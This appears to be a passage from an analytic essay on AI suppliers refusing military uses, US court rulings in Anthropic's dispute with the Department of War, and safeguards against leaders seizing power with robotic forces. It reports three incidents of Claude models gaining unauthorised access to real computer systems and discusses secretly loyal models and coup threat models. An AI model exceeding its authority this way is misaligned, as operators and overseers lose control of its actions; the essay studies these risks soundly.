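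Anthropic's power to refuse was narrower than either threat suggested. Its limits on use existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a copy the department already had. It could decline to sign a new contract or to supply the next model. SpaceX's action against Russia's unauthorised Starlink terminals worked much faster because SpaceX ran the service itself. A faction with its own copy of a model could keep using it after the supplier objected, though the copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

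### What the courts decided

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. In her order, she described the measures as unlawful retaliation for public criticism but accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

The government had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second law covers interference by "any person", and the appeals court decided that the second law does not require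 hostile intent.

The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also accepted the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

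The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

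Anthropic's refusal forced the government to plan a six-month transition away from a product that Hegseth had praised, but it didn't keep AI out of the military. The company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller firm facing such losses might have given in. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, so a government that replaces one supplier may still face objections from employees of the next.

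Critics on both sides doubt that companies should have this role. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes the California decision but objects that, unless Congress acts, Americans' privacy depends on the "whims of private companies". A supplier's refusal is a weak protection against a would-be dictator, since executives may agree with him, fear him or want his money. In a civil war, the supplier might also have no independent court to turn to.

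### Machines that exceed their orders

All of this assumes that AI systems do what their commanders tell them. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and another called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The California court noted that the same could be said of other companies' models.

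Five months after Amodei published his statement, his company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents are evidence that a capable model can act outside the limits its operators meant to set. However, none involved weapons, and we can infer little from three incidents about how often a military system would exceed its authority.

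A leader who relies on automated weapons has more reason to fear an error he cannot quickly stop than a conspiracy among the machines. If robots attacked an allied clan's militia, the clan might change sides whatever the cause. He could require human approval for every strike, but he would then need more people he trusted. Better testing would also help, but a small faction might have few specialists able to do it, and they could easily hide what they found.

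### Whether safeguards would hold

Besides several suppliers and divided command, Forethought wants independent teams to check models for secret loyalties. It also wants security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with the models. These measures would limit what a faction could seize. They are mainly for states, because a leader who plans to use a private robot army has no reason to adopt them.

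Having several suppliers protects against a company that secretly makes its systems loyal to its chief executive, because other companies' machines could oppose them. But it also weakens a supplier that openly refuses an abusive order, as Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows. A sole supplier could resist the government more effectively, but would also be much more dangerous if it wanted power for itself. Laws that applied the same limits to every supplier would avoid this trade-off if the government obeyed them.

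Machines could also refuse unlawful orders. Forethought thinks that limits built into the technology would be harder for a leader to remove alone than limits on paper, which were all Anthropic had. The appeals court's ruling makes building in such limits more difficult in the United States, because it lets the department exclude a company on the grounds that its model tends to refuse. The department's concern is reasonable, since a weapon that wrongly refuses in battle could get soldiers killed. A narrow rule, such as refusing to attack the legislature, would cause fewer problems than a general instruction to judge every order, but a leader could avoid giving the few orders it forbids.

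Dividing command is an older safeguard against coups. Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed in states with several armed forces independent of one another, though creating a new force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. A robotic army could follow the same principle by requiring, for example, any three of five officials to approve a large deployment inside the country. No single official could then seize the force, and the death or disloyalty of one would not paralyse it. To seize it, a leader who was one of the five would need two accomplices, or enough influence over appointments to choose the officials himself.

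Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on his way to seizing power, but it expects safeguards to help anyway, partly because some leaders will try only if it looks easy. That seems right for safeguards that are already in force and have defenders in the army, the courts and the legislature. A government that waits until a crisis to divide command of the machines may find that the leader already controls them.

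Dividing command makes a quick coup harder, but it could also make a failed one more violent. If five commanders each control a fifth of a state's machines and one rebels, the other four can oppose him, but they may also split two against two. Sudan's rulers divided their armed forces partly to protect themselves from coups, and the two largest forces later fought each other for control of the country. Requiring several officials to approve any use of the machines carries less of this risk than giving each official separate control of some of them.
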